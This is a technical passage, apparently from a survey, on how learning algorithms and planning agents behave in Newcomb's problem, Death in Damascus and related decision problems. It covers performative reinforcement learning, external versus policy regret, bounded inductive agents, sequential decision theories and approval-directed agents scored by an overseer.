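Death in Damascus shows how the penalty works. With γ = 0, the occupancy measure is just the two action probabilities. If the current probability of staying is d, retraining sets the next one to 1/2 − (10/λ)(d − 1/2). The learner still alternates between favoring one city and favoring the other, but the swings shrink if λ is above 10. With ε_r = 10 and ε_p = 0, the theorem requires λ above 240, which is sufficient but far from necessary here.

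The same condition applies to Newcomb's problem, where the retrained policy one-boxes with probability 1/2 − 5/(2λ) once λ is at least 5. At λ = 240, this is 49%, and the policy earns 7.45. It earns more than always two-boxing only because the penalty pushes it toward choosing at random. A weaker penalty brings the policy closer to two-boxing and lowers its earnings. Mandal and colleagues show that retraining can come close to the optimal policy, but their bound on the shortfall approaches zero only as the environment's response to the policy does.

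One experiment tested retraining on a gridworld, a simulated board where one agent steers towards a goal and others can override its moves. When λ was 1, retraining did not converge if the other agents responded too sharply to small changes in the policy. When they responded more gently, it converged only if λ was large enough.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the result to large environments where a limited number of features describe many states. The required λ then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states, but the transitions must also respond weakly enough to the policy, whatever the value of λ.

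Mandal and colleagues prove that a learner that takes one small gradient step after each deployment, instead of retraining fully, also converges to the stable policy under similar conditions. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that when several learners train at once, ordinary policy-gradient updates lead to an approximately stable equilibrium.

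### Comparing nearby policies

Finding the optimal policy requires the second part of the slope. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that designers can rarely calculate it, because data typically depend on a deployed model in complex ways. But they can deploy two slightly different policies and compare the total rewards.

In Newcomb's problem, a learner at p = 0.5 could deploy p = 0.6 for a while and then p = 0.4. It earns an average of 8 per round at 0.6 and 7 at 0.4. Dividing the difference in earnings, 1, by the difference in p, 0.2, gives the full slope of 5. The learner doesn't need to know how the predictor works, because the rewards already include the predictor's response.

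This works only if the predictor's forecast changes with the policy. If it kept forecasting from p = 0.5, the first policy would earn 7 and the second 8, and the same calculation would give −5. If its forecast moved a fraction k of the way to the new policy, the estimate would be −5 + 10k, so the learner would move towards one-boxing only if k were above one half. A car company testing two driving styles would therefore have to keep each one long enough for other drivers to notice.

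Ordinary exploration can't replace this test, because exploratory actions come from a policy that the predictor already knows.

The comparison takes many rounds because the rewards are noisy. With policies of 0.6 and 0.4, the learner needs about 240 rounds of each before the difference is twice its standard error, and with 0.51 and 0.49 it needs about 25,000. Using closer policies takes more rounds, but it gives a more accurate estimate of the slope in problems where the slope varies with the policy.

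Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm for problems with many states. The algorithm picks a random direction in the space of policies and estimates the slope in that direction by evaluating two policies, one slightly to each side of the current one. It averages these estimates over many directions, then moves part of the way towards a policy that favours the actions with the highest estimated slopes.

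Following the full gradient can still lead to a suboptimal local maximum. In the coordination game, a learner that chooses *a* less than a third of the time moves towards always choosing *b*, which earns 1 instead of the 2 it would get from always choosing *a*. Chen and Huang address this by adding a bonus of −λ log π(a) to each reward, which encourages random choice. If λ is large enough, only one local maximum remains. With λ at 1.5, a learner in the coordination game ends up choosing *a* about 91% of the time from any starting point, and earns 1.66.

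In Newcomb's problem with λ = 1, the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus one-boxes 99.3% of the time. An ordinary policy-gradient learner with the same bonus would settle on one-boxing 0.7% of the time, the same rate as a softmax learner with a temperature of 1.

Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm comes within any chosen ε of the optimum for reward plus bonus. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that λ is large compared with the response. By their formula, λ would have to be about 57 in Newcomb's problem, and the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus would then one-box only 52% of the time. So large a λ is unnecessary in this problem, because the objective has a single peak for every positive λ.

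The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations, apart from a logarithmic factor. Each evaluation must be accurate to about ε², which takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds with ordinary sampling. Halving ε could therefore multiply the total number of rounds by about 256. In a simulation with λ = 0.5, the algorithm did better than repeated retraining, whether or not the score included the bonus.

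### Modelling the response

A designer who knows how the environment responds can calculate the missing part instead of measuring it. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, add two terms to the usual estimator. At each step, let G be the total discounted reward from that point on, minus the average total from that state. The contribution of the step is then

G [∇ log π(a | s) + ∇ log P(s′ | s, a)] + ∇r(s, a)

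where ∇ means the slope with respect to the policy's parameters, P is the transition probability and r the expected reward. The first term is REINFORCE with a baseline. The second credits the policy for making good next states more likely, and the third for raising the rewards themselves. In Newcomb's problem, the third term contributes the missing +10.

G has to be calculated from the rewards that actually followed, as it is in their algorithm. But their theorem uses the expected advantage of the action, which doesn't depend on the next state. With that advantage, the transition term would average to zero, because the probabilities of the possible next states always sum to 1.

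The learner can't obtain ∇P or ∇r from its rewards alone. The programmer has to supply a model of how the environment responds to the policy, for example that the predictor fills the box with probability p, and knowing this is already most of what it takes to solve Newcomb's problem.

The convergence guarantee is also weak. For one family of environments, Basu and colleagues show that the algorithm gets within ε + R/(1 − γ) of the optimum, where rewards lie between −R and R. Further training reduces ε but not the second term, which is half the range of possible total rewards. Every policy would meet such a guarantee in Newcomb's problem, where rewards reach 15 but the worst policy earns only 5 less than the best. Basu and colleagues suggest that some error of this kind may be inherent in performative reinforcement learning.

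The algorithm did better in practice than its guarantee. On a gridworld, over 1,000 iterations and 20 random seeds, its total reward rose from around 0 to about 18, or to 11 with a bonus for random choice. The reward from repeated retraining stayed near 0, and a version that also used data from earlier deployments improved little. The retrained policy hardly changed from one iteration to the next, so a designer who checked only for stability would have preferred the worse method. Basu and colleagues tested no other environment and say that no other benchmark was available.

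### Estimating only the missing part

The most recent method, from *Partially Informed Stochastic Optimization via Zeroth-Order Residual Tracking* (Chayti, Mirrokni and Jaggi, 2026), combines the two approaches. It takes the first part of the slope from the ordinary policy gradient and keeps a running estimate of the second. At each step, it deploys two nearby policies to measure the full slope in one random direction. It then uses the difference between this measurement and the slope implied by its current estimates to correct the running estimate.

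In Newcomb's problem, the ordinary gradient is −5 and the measured slope averages +5. The running estimate of the response starts at zero and approaches 10. Since the response is 10 at every p, the estimate remains correct as the policy changes. In Death in Damascus, the response is 10 − 20d, so the algorithm has to keep updating its estimate as d changes. In general, the method gains most when the response varies little between policies, even if the response is large.

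Chayti and colleagues count deployed policies separately from rounds of experience, which matters when a predictor needs time to learn about each policy. For a policy with m parameters, their basic method needs on the order of m²/ε⁶ deployments to reach a point where the slope is about ε. Playing more rounds with each policy reduces this to the order of m²/ε² deployments, while the total number of rounds stays of the same order. This guarantees only a small slope, so the learner may still stop at the worse peak in a problem like the coordination game.

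On the gridworld, Chayti and colleagues' method did best among those that learn about the environment's response only by deploying policies. Basu and colleagues' algorithm improved faster, but Chayti and colleagues had given it the exact derivatives of that response.

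## Do low-regret bandit algorithms succeed in Newcomb's problem?

Computer scientists usually judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, meaning how much more some alternative would have earned. The standard measure, external regret, assumes that the predictions would have been the same under the alternative. Always one-boxing in Newcomb's problem therefore has high external regret and always two-boxing has none, even though one-boxing earns twice as much. An algorithm with low external regret must then two-box against a policy predictor. Researchers have proposed other measures that favour one-boxing, but those have problems too.

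### What external regret compares

Let u_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the reward in round t, which may depend on every action so far. External regret over T rounds is

max Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, a) − Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_t)

where the maximum runs over the fixed actions a. The alternative replaces only the current action in each round and leaves the history as it was, so the predictor has no reason to respond.

With boxes of 5 and 10 and a policy predictor, an agent that always one-boxes earns 10 a round. It would have earned 15 by taking both boxes with the same contents, so its regret is 5 a round. An agent that always two-boxes earns 5 and would have earned nothing by one-boxing, so its regret is 0. In general, a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns 5 + 5p a round and has a regret of 5p, so minimising regret also minimises earnings.

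CDT also compares options by holding the contents fixed while varying the action. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept external regret as the right measure of success and say that the one-boxer wasted 5 in every round.

### Hedge and EXP3

The Hedge algorithm is for learners that see, after each round, the payoff each action would have given. It keeps a weight for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the action's loss on a scale from 0 to 1 and η is a learning rate. In Newcomb's problem, the loss can be 15 minus the payoff, divided by 15.

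A bandit learner sees only the reward of the action it took. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) explains that EXP3 therefore applies Hedge to estimated losses. If the learner took an action that had probability p and incurred loss ℓ, the estimated loss for that action is ℓ/p, and the estimate for every other action is 0. Suppose both actions have probability 0.5 and the learner one-boxes, for a reward of 10 and a loss of 1/3. EXP3 then records 2/3 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. As in REINFORCE, dividing by the probability makes the estimates correct on average.

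For K actions over T rounds, EXP3's expected regret is at most √(2TK ln K), according to *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025). Seeing only one action's loss per round adds a factor of √K compared with Hedge, according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Total regret grows more slowly than T, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. Rewards may depend on the learner's past actions, provided that they are fixed before it draws its next action.

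A policy predictor meets this condition, so the bound limits how often EXP3 can one-box. Each round of one-boxing adds 5 to the regret. With rewards between 0 and 15, the bound lets EXP3 one-box in at most about 500 of the first 10,000 rounds on average, and about 5,000 of the first million. EXP3 therefore ends up earning about 5 per round. The ε-greedy learner that one-boxed 98% of the time earned 9.90 per round but had an external regret of 4.9 per round.

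An action predictor does not meet the condition, because its forecast is correlated with the action the learner draws. Against an action predictor that is right 90% of the time, EXP3 learns to one-box, as simpler value-based learners do. It therefore has an external regret of 5 per round.

### Letting the predictor respond

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that external regret assumes an impossible situation, in which the environment reacts to what the player did while the player "somehow manages to secretly play" something else. A designer can also lower an algorithm's external regret by making the alternatives look worse, without making the algorithm earn more. Always two-boxing does this, because it keeps the opaque box empty and makes one-boxing look worthless.

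Their replacement, policy regret, changes the whole history:

max Σ u_t(a, …, a) − Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_t)

In Newcomb's problem, the best fixed action is now one-boxing, which would have earned 10 with the predictor responding. The verdict is reversed:

| Probability of one-boxing | The policy earns | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

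The two regrets always sum to 5, so no learner can make both small.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee low policy regret if rewards can depend on all of the learner's past actions. With two actions, any algorithm takes one of them first with a probability of at least one half. An environment designed to exploit that algorithm can give the lowest reward in every later round if the learner starts with that action, and the highest reward if it starts with the other. The learner's later actions don't affect its rewards, so its external regret is zero, but its policy regret grows in proportion to T.

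If the environment responds only to the last m actions, there is a remedy called mini-batching. The learner draws an action from EXP3, repeats it for τ rounds, and gives EXP3 the average loss over the batch. For τ longer than m, this converts a regret bound R into a bound on policy regret:

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches raise the first term because EXP3 makes fewer updates, and lower the second because the environment spends less of the time responding to the previous batch. With the best τ, policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3). Later work has shown that no bandit algorithm can guarantee a slower rate.

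If the predictor expects the learner to repeat its last action, m is 1, and for a million rounds the formula gives batches of about 47 rounds. A batch of one-boxing averages at least 9.8 per round even if the opaque box is empty in the first round, and a batch of two-boxing averages at most 5.2 even if that box is full in the first round. EXP3 therefore learns to one-box, and the bound ensures that it earns at least about 9.36 per round on average over the million rounds.

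Arora, Dekel and Tewari left open whether EXP3 might have low policy regret without batches. It does not with this predictor, because two-boxing always pays 5 more than one-boxing within a single round. Plain EXP3 therefore learns to two-box and has a policy regret of nearly 5 per round.

Batches can also help against a policy predictor, but only if the predictor reads the program's current state. After the first round of a batch, such a predictor can see which action the program will repeat, and it fills the box accordingly. If the predictor knows only the probabilities with which the program chose that action, two-boxing still pays 5 more in every round of the batch.

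### When the two kinds of regret conflict

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that low external regret and high reward can conflict even more sharply than in Newcomb's problem. In its example, any action pays 0 if the previous two actions differed. If they were the same, repeating that action pays 1/2 and switching pays 1. Always repeating one action earns the most, but it has an external regret of 1/2 per round. Any algorithm with low external regret earns almost nothing.

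They defend external regret by arguing that such environments are contrived, because real opponents pursue their own interests and usually adapt slowly. If both players in a game use low-regret algorithms whose behaviour hardly changes when a few recent moves change, both also have low policy regret. EXP3 is such an algorithm, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of it, a few rounds of cooperation would barely affect the opponent, and neither player loses much by defecting. Newcomb's predictor is different because it responds fully and at once.

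Policy regret also depends on which alternatives the policy is compared with. In Death in Damascus, a man who always goes to the same city dies every time. If the alternatives are only fixed actions, his policy regret is zero, because always going to the other city would be just as fatal. If they also include choosing a city by tossing a fair coin, his regret rises to 5 per round.

The problem must also specify how the predictor would treat a different program. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an environment that simulates EXP3 and makes each action's loss equal to its probability under EXP3, much as Death does. EXP3 moves towards equal probabilities and, with two actions, loses half the time. A player who always took one action would lose very little, because the environment would still simulate EXP3, which would give that action a low probability. A predictor that read the player's actual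 policy would predict the action correctly.

Some learners receive more information than a bandit does. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) studies a learner that observes samples of the data its deployed model produces, as well as its own score. This is like seeing after each round whether the opaque box was full. If the data change smoothly with the model, the paper's algorithm keeps regret low and ends with a nearly optimal model.

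### Stable mixtures of policies

Low external regret guarantees a form of stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) considers a learner that draws a policy from a mixture μ and deploys it. The environment then responds to the drawn policy. The mixture is performatively stable if no fixed policy would have earned more, on average, in the environments that the drawn policies produced. The stability gap is how much more the best fixed policy would have earned.

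Their theorem covers any algorithm with low external regret, and the environment may respond to the algorithm's policies in any way, including abruptly. If the algorithm deploys π₁, …, π_T, then the mixture that gives each of these policies equal weight has an expected gap of at most Regret(T)/T. The gap is the regret per round plus a term due to luck in the sampled rewards, which averages to zero. When regret grows as √T, the gap shrinks as 1/√T.

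This makes stability possible where no single policy is stable. Suppose a school helps a student if the predicted chance of graduating is at most one half. Helped students always graduate and the others never do, so a prediction of one half or less should have been 1, and a higher prediction should have been 0. If the predictor is retrained on only the latest result, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If it is retrained on all past results, its predictions approach one half, and the mixture of these predictions becomes stable and approaches the lowest possible squared error. Farina and Perdomo base the example on a real pattern in Wisconsin schools, where graduation rates jump at the cutoff for extra help.

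Randomising between policies differs from randomising within one. Suppose the man in Damascus alternates between a policy of always staying and a policy of always leaving. Death knows which policy he is using each day, so he always dies and earns 0. If Death's choices had stayed the same, going to either city every day would have kept him safe half the time and earned 5 on average, so the gap is 5. Choosing a city by coin toss every day also earns 5 on average, which leaves no gap.

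In this problem, the gap is at least 20 times the average squared distance between the probability of staying and one half. A low-regret learner must therefore usually stay with probability close to one half, and it survives nearly half the time, unlike an ε-greedy learner.

A stable mixture can also be better than any ratifiable policy. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a loss scores −10. If a learner deploys "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" equally often, and each time faces an opponent who copies the deployed policy, every round is a draw and scores 0. Any fixed move would have averaged −3 against the same opponents, so the mixture is stable. The only ratifiable policy, which randomises evenly in each round, averages −3.

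But mixing does not help in Newcomb's problem. The gap is 5 times the average probability of one-boxing, so only two-boxing is stable. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can be the worst available. They argue for stability because it removes the designer's reason to keep retraining, and they leave open when stable solutions are also optimal.

The main practical difficulty is the number of policies the learner must deploy. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform may collect plenty of data but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. At the 1/√T rate, reaching a gap of 0.001 takes on the order of a million deployments. For convex losses, their newer method needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the gap. For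 a gap of 0.001, that is about 7 deployments per parameter, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

They also show that the average of the mixture is a stable model if the loss is sufficiently curved and the environment responds weakly. Outside those conditions, replacing the mixture with its average can lower the reward. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the average of the three fixed policies plays each move with probability 1/3, and using it instead of the mixture would lower the reward from 0 to −3.

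### Why several states make stability harder

With several states, a mixture can be locally stable but not globally stable. Mandal defines both kinds of stability by adding up how much an alternative policy would gain at each state, weighted by how often the deployed policy visits that state for local stability, or how often the alternative would visit it for global stability.

In one example, a run has ten stages with two actions at each. One action is safe, and the other ends the run with probability 0.2. The environment has two versions that differ in which action is safe, and it responds to each policy with the version in which that policy does worse. A learner can mix policies that take each action about half the time, choosing them so that the two versions arise equally often. These policies finish the run about 35% of the time. Changing the action at one stage would gain as much in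 one version as it lost in the other, so the mixture is locally stable.

But always taking the same action would finish every run in one version and 11% of runs in the other, or about 55% on average. The mixture is therefore not globally stable, and Mandal proves that no mixture in this kind of problem is. The fixed action does better because a run requires surviving many stages in a row. With only one stage, it would succeed 100% of the time in one version and 80% in the other, and the average of 90% is no better than the mixture.

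The two tests coincide in a bandit for the same reason. A bandit has only one state, and every policy visits it equally often, so the weights are identical.

Mandal's algorithm runs Hedge separately in each state, with updates weighted by how often the policy visits that state. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the local gap after T rounds is at most

√(S ln A / 2T) / (1 − γ)²

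whatever the environment does. In Death in Damascus, where S is 1, γ is 0 and rewards reach 10, this gives a gap of at most 0.06 after 10,000 rounds. It assumes that the learner observes the value of every action. A second version handles sampled experience at the same 1/√T rate.

Global stability requires a limit on how much the transition probabilities can vary between policies, but the rewards may respond in any way. If the probabilities stay within a total distance ε_P of some reference, an unweighted version of the algorithm reduces the global gap to at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³. Mandal also shows that learners with a limited number of sampled runs cannot always reduce the gap below an amount proportional to γε_P/(1 − γ).

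### Agents that ignore untaken actions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, reject low regret as a requirement of rationality. In their theory, an action that isn't taken has no reward, so the agent's reward can't be compared with what it would have earned by acting differently. They argue that requiring low regret can amount to requiring an agent to minimise its earnings. Low regret can also fail to distinguish good policies from bad ones. If the transparent box in Newcomb's problem is empty, one-boxing and two-boxing pay the same once the prediction is fixed, so every policy has zero external regret, even though always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns nothing.

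In another of their examples, an agent chooses between a sure payment of 1/2 and a gamble that pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses the sure payment, so taking the gamble always pays 0. A deterministic agent that always takes the sure payment earns the most it can, but its external regret is 1/2 per round because the gamble would have paid 1. It could halve its regret by taking the gamble every other round, but this would also halve its earnings.

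Their alternative is the boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. In each round, the agent chooses an action and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are simple programs that each recommend an action and promise a reward. The agent is a BRIA if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
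- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it infinitely often by taking the recommended action. The rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

So the agent may reject an attractive promise only if the hypothesis has a bad record.

They build such an agent from an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and cannot win again until its allowance builds up.

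Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "one-box for 10" and "two-box for 15", and the predictor foresees the agent's action. The one-boxing hypothesis pays 10 and gets 10 back. The two-boxing hypothesis wins only when its balance exceeds 10, and it then gets back 5. With one of the allowances that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, scaled to these boxes, the two-boxing hypothesis wins at about rounds 9, 33 and 124. Each of its wins comes almost four times as late as the one before, so the long-run frequency of one-boxing is 1.

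If the agent can easily identify an option that pays at least L whenever the agent takes it, any BRIA that considers all efficiently computable hypotheses earns an average of at least L in the long run, whether or not it uses the auction. The option always pays at least as much as promised by the hypothesis that recommends it and promises L, so the agent can estimate less than L only finitely often. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must reach L. In Newcomb's problem, L is 10 for one-boxing, and two-boxing pays only 5, so the agent must one-box almost all the time. A similar theorem for options with random rewards implies that the agent one-boxes and earns an average of 9 when an action predictor is right 90% of the time.

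Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that these agents generally choose as EDT recommends in such problems, although the agents need not calculate conditional expectations. A causal decision theorist will object that the agent could have received 15 in each round that paid 10. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that the 15 is the reward for a choice the agent did not make.

The promises and estimates also correct a weakness in simply repeating what has worked. Suppose an agent picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. It compares two rules, one that always takes the highest number and one that sometimes takes a lower one. If the agent happens to test the first rule mainly on lists of small numbers, that rule can have the lower average reward even though it is better. A hypothesis can avoid this problem by promising only as much reward as each list allows.

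### Randomising and looking ahead

The one-boxing result assumes that the predictor foresees the agent's tests. The auction is deterministic, so a policy predictor can work out the action as easily as an action predictor can. If an agent two-boxed and tested one-boxing only rarely and at random, it would find the box empty in almost every test. The hypothesis "one-box for 10" would then have a bad record, and the agent could be a BRIA while two-boxing forever.

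Being predictable is a disadvantage in Death in Damascus. The table shows the long-run reward per round against a predictor that reads the program's current state but cannot foresee its random draws:

| | Newcomb's problem | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| EXP3 | 5 | 5 |
| EXP3 in long batches | almost 10 | almost 0 |
| Auction-based BRIA | 10 | 0 |
| Best policy | 10 | 5 |

Committing to an action determines whether the box is filled in Newcomb's problem and where Death goes in Death in Damascus. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that programs can nearly always randomise in practice, but think it odd for a theory of rationality to depend on this. If the problem includes a coin toss as a separate option, then by their theorem on random rewards, a BRIA earns at least as much as the coin toss.

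The theory also covers only the current reward. Against the predictor that expects a repeat of the last action, a hypothesis with access to that action can promise the exact reward for two-boxing. To match these promises on average, the agent must two-box almost always, so it earns 5, while EXP3 with batches would earn nearly 10. The theorems concern only the long run and don't establish how soon an agent will behave well.

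Two BRIAs can cooperate even though neither plans ahead. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that they can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's payoffs, defecting guarantees 5, so two BRIAs can settle on mutual cooperation and earn 10 each, whereas low-regret learners must end up defecting.

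The same theorem allows much less fair outcomes. One agent could defect against a cooperator in a third of the rounds and cooperate in the rest, earning 11.67 on average while the other earned 6.67. The proof sustains such patterns by coordinating the agents' tests. When one agent tests the hypothesis that it can earn 15 by defecting, the other defects too, so the tester earns only 5. The theorem shows that suitable pairs of agents exist, but not that two independently designed agents would coordinate in this way.

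## Which decision theory do learners with a model of the world follow?

A learner that plans with a model of the world follows whichever decision theory its designer builds into the planning step. The planner must calculate an expected reward for each action, and the designer must choose whether it does so by conditioning on the action, as in EDT, or by intervening on it, as in CDT. The designer of a value-based learner doesn't face this choice because the learner averages the rewards it has received. The choice can determine whether a planner one-boxes, although what the model includes and who sets the reward also matter.

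### Two calculations from one model

Suppose a planner has an accurate model of Newcomb's problem, with boxes worth 5 and 10 and a predictor that guesses the action correctly 90% of the time. As before, conditioning on the action gives an expected payoff of 9 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, while intervening on it makes two-boxing better by 5. More data would improve the model, but the designer would still have to choose which calculation the planner uses.

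Intervening also requires knowing what causes what. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) model the world with a hidden state that can influence both the agent's actions and its observations. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full. They point out that a modeller can remove the hidden state and treat the same uncertainty as chance events that follow the action. The opaque box then has a 90% chance of being full after one-boxing and 10% after two-boxing.

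Each sequence of actions and observations has the same probability in both models, so conditioning still gives 9 and 6. Intervening in the second model also gives 9 and 6, because in that model the action causes the contents of the box. A causal planner that uses the second model will therefore one-box. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. A learner that builds its model only from its own actions and rewards has the same difficulty, since both models fit that data equally well.

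### Three theories for a sequence of decisions

Most real agents make many decisions, and each one can provide evidence about the hidden state. Let h be the history of actions and observations so far, a the next action, e the observation that follows it, and u(e) its utility. The agent has a model μ and intends to follow policy π until the end of a fixed lifetime. Everitt and colleagues define three ways to value the next action, each a sum over the possible observations e:

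- action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
- policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a, π) [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
- causal: V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, do(a)) [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

The last term is the value of everything that comes later, calculated by the same theory. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence about the hidden state, while a policy-evidential agent also treats the later actions it plans to take as evidence. There is only one causal version, because intervening on a whole policy provides no more evidence than intervening on a single action.

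Their main example extends the smoking case. A parasite makes people fond of cats, and the agent has a 50% chance of being infected. It can pay a doctor 4 to remove the parasite. If it doesn't, it meets a kitten with probability 1 if it is healthy and 0.2 if it is infected. Infected agents fall ill immediately if they meet no kitten, and after the meeting if they do. According to the model, infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Illness lowers the agent's payoff by 10, and petting the kitten raises it by 1.

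| | See the doctor | Skip the doctor | What it would do with a kitten | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | −4 | −4.29 | Not pet it | Doctor |
| Policy-evidential | −4 | −3.55 | Not pet it | No doctor |
| Causal | −4 | −4.40 | Pet it | Doctor |

Without the doctor, the agent has a 40% chance of falling ill immediately, which contributes −4 to the total. In the other 60% of cases it meets a kitten and has a 1/6 probability of being infected. For an action-evidential agent, not petting the kitten lowers this probability to 1/21, so the total is −4 − 0.6 × 10/21, or about −4.29. For a causal agent, the probability stays at 1/6 whatever it does, so it pets the kitten, and the total is −4.40.

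Before it has met a kitten, the policy-evidential agent already counts its future restraint as evidence. This lowers the probability it assigns to immediate illness from 40% to 32%, which makes skipping the doctor look better. If the parasite doesn't actually influence this agent's decisions, the agent's plan has an average loss of 5, the highest of any plan in the table.

This result depends on an arbitrary detail of the model. After the agent falls ill, it takes one more action that has no effect, and the model gives each option a probability of one half. Conditioning on the whole policy includes conditioning on this action, which halves the weight of the cases where the agent falls ill immediately. If the model predicted the action with certainty, skipping the doctor would be worth −5.12, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. Keeping to a policy of not petting kittens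 would then be slight evidence of infection, because infected agents seldom meet a kitten and so seldom get the chance to break the policy.

The theories also differ in extended versions of Newcomb's problem with Nozick's prizes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. In one version, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. A causal agent signs, one-boxes and ends up with $700,000. Both kinds of evidential agent would one-box without the contract, so they refuse it and expect $990,000.

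In another version, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The evidential agents prefer not to look, because they would take both boxes once they knew the contents. By the policy-evidential formula, looking and then one-boxing whatever the box contains is also worth $990,000. But the agent would abandon this plan as soon as it saw the contents, and the theory allows only plans that the agent would carry out.

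Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its agents obtain. By this standard, the causal theory does badly in the Newcomb problems and the evidential theories do badly in the parasite problems, so they accept neither as the final answer.

### When an overseer sets the reward

Many agents learn from scores assigned by an overseer, a person or program that must itself estimate how well an action turned out. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise such a score, R, which is the overseer's estimate of the resulting utility U. If the agent takes action a and the overseer observes o, an overseer who uses EDT calculates E[U | a, o], and one who uses CDT calculates E[U | do(a), o]. The agent chooses its action by E[R | a] if it uses EDT, or by E[R | do(a)] if it uses CDT.

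If the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent received, it learns nothing more about the payoff from the agent's action, so both of the overseer's formulas give the same score. The agent has to predict this score before it acts, so the result depends on the agent's own decision theory.

If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, the score depends only on that action and any private information the overseer has about how to score. The action causes the score directly, so the agent gets the same answer whether it conditions on the action or intervenes on it. The result therefore depends on the overseer's decision theory.

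The table shows both cases for boxes of 5 and 10 and 90% accuracy. The causal calculations assume that the opaque box is full with probability one half.

| The overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Expected score for one-boxing | Expected score for two-boxing | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money | EDT | Either | 9 | 6 | One box |
| The money | CDT | Either | 5 | 10 | Both boxes |
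| Only the action | Either | EDT | 9 | 6 | One box |
| Only the action | Either | CDT | 5 | 10 | Both boxes |

Oesterheld considers only these two extremes in detail and notes that real overseers may use both kinds of information. For example, suppose a causal agent's evidential overseer checks the money in a random share c of cases and otherwise scores the agent on its action alone. Two-boxing scores 5 more when the overseer checks, and one-boxing scores 3 more when the overseer doesn't. The agent therefore one-boxes if 3(1 − c) > 5c, that is, if the overseer checks in less than 37.5% of cases.

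When only the action is visible, an overseer who believes in CDT can make the agent two-box only by giving scores that do not match what the overseer believes happened. After the agent has one-boxed, causal and evidential theorists agree that it has probably received 10. They disagree only about whether this estimate should have guided the choice. If the overseer reports the estimate honestly, the agent learns that one-boxing scores 9 and two-boxing scores 6, so it one-boxes.

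Oesterheld suggests that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices should have the overseer score each action before seeing its results. This would make the scores less accurate, which might slow learning. The analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world. However, an ordinary bandit learner would also learn to one-box if its reward were always 9 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing.

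### Agents that predict their own actions

The models discussed so far describe the agent's surroundings and treat the agent's own actions as inputs or as clues to a hidden state. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that specifies how the agent behaves and how everything else responds. The agent gives each universe a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and every observation.

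The agent plans by conditioning on each possible action, following the action-evidential theory. Meulemans and colleagues chose this theory partly because it makes new forms of cooperation possible, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. Their agents reason evidentially by design, so the results do not show that learning leads to EDT.

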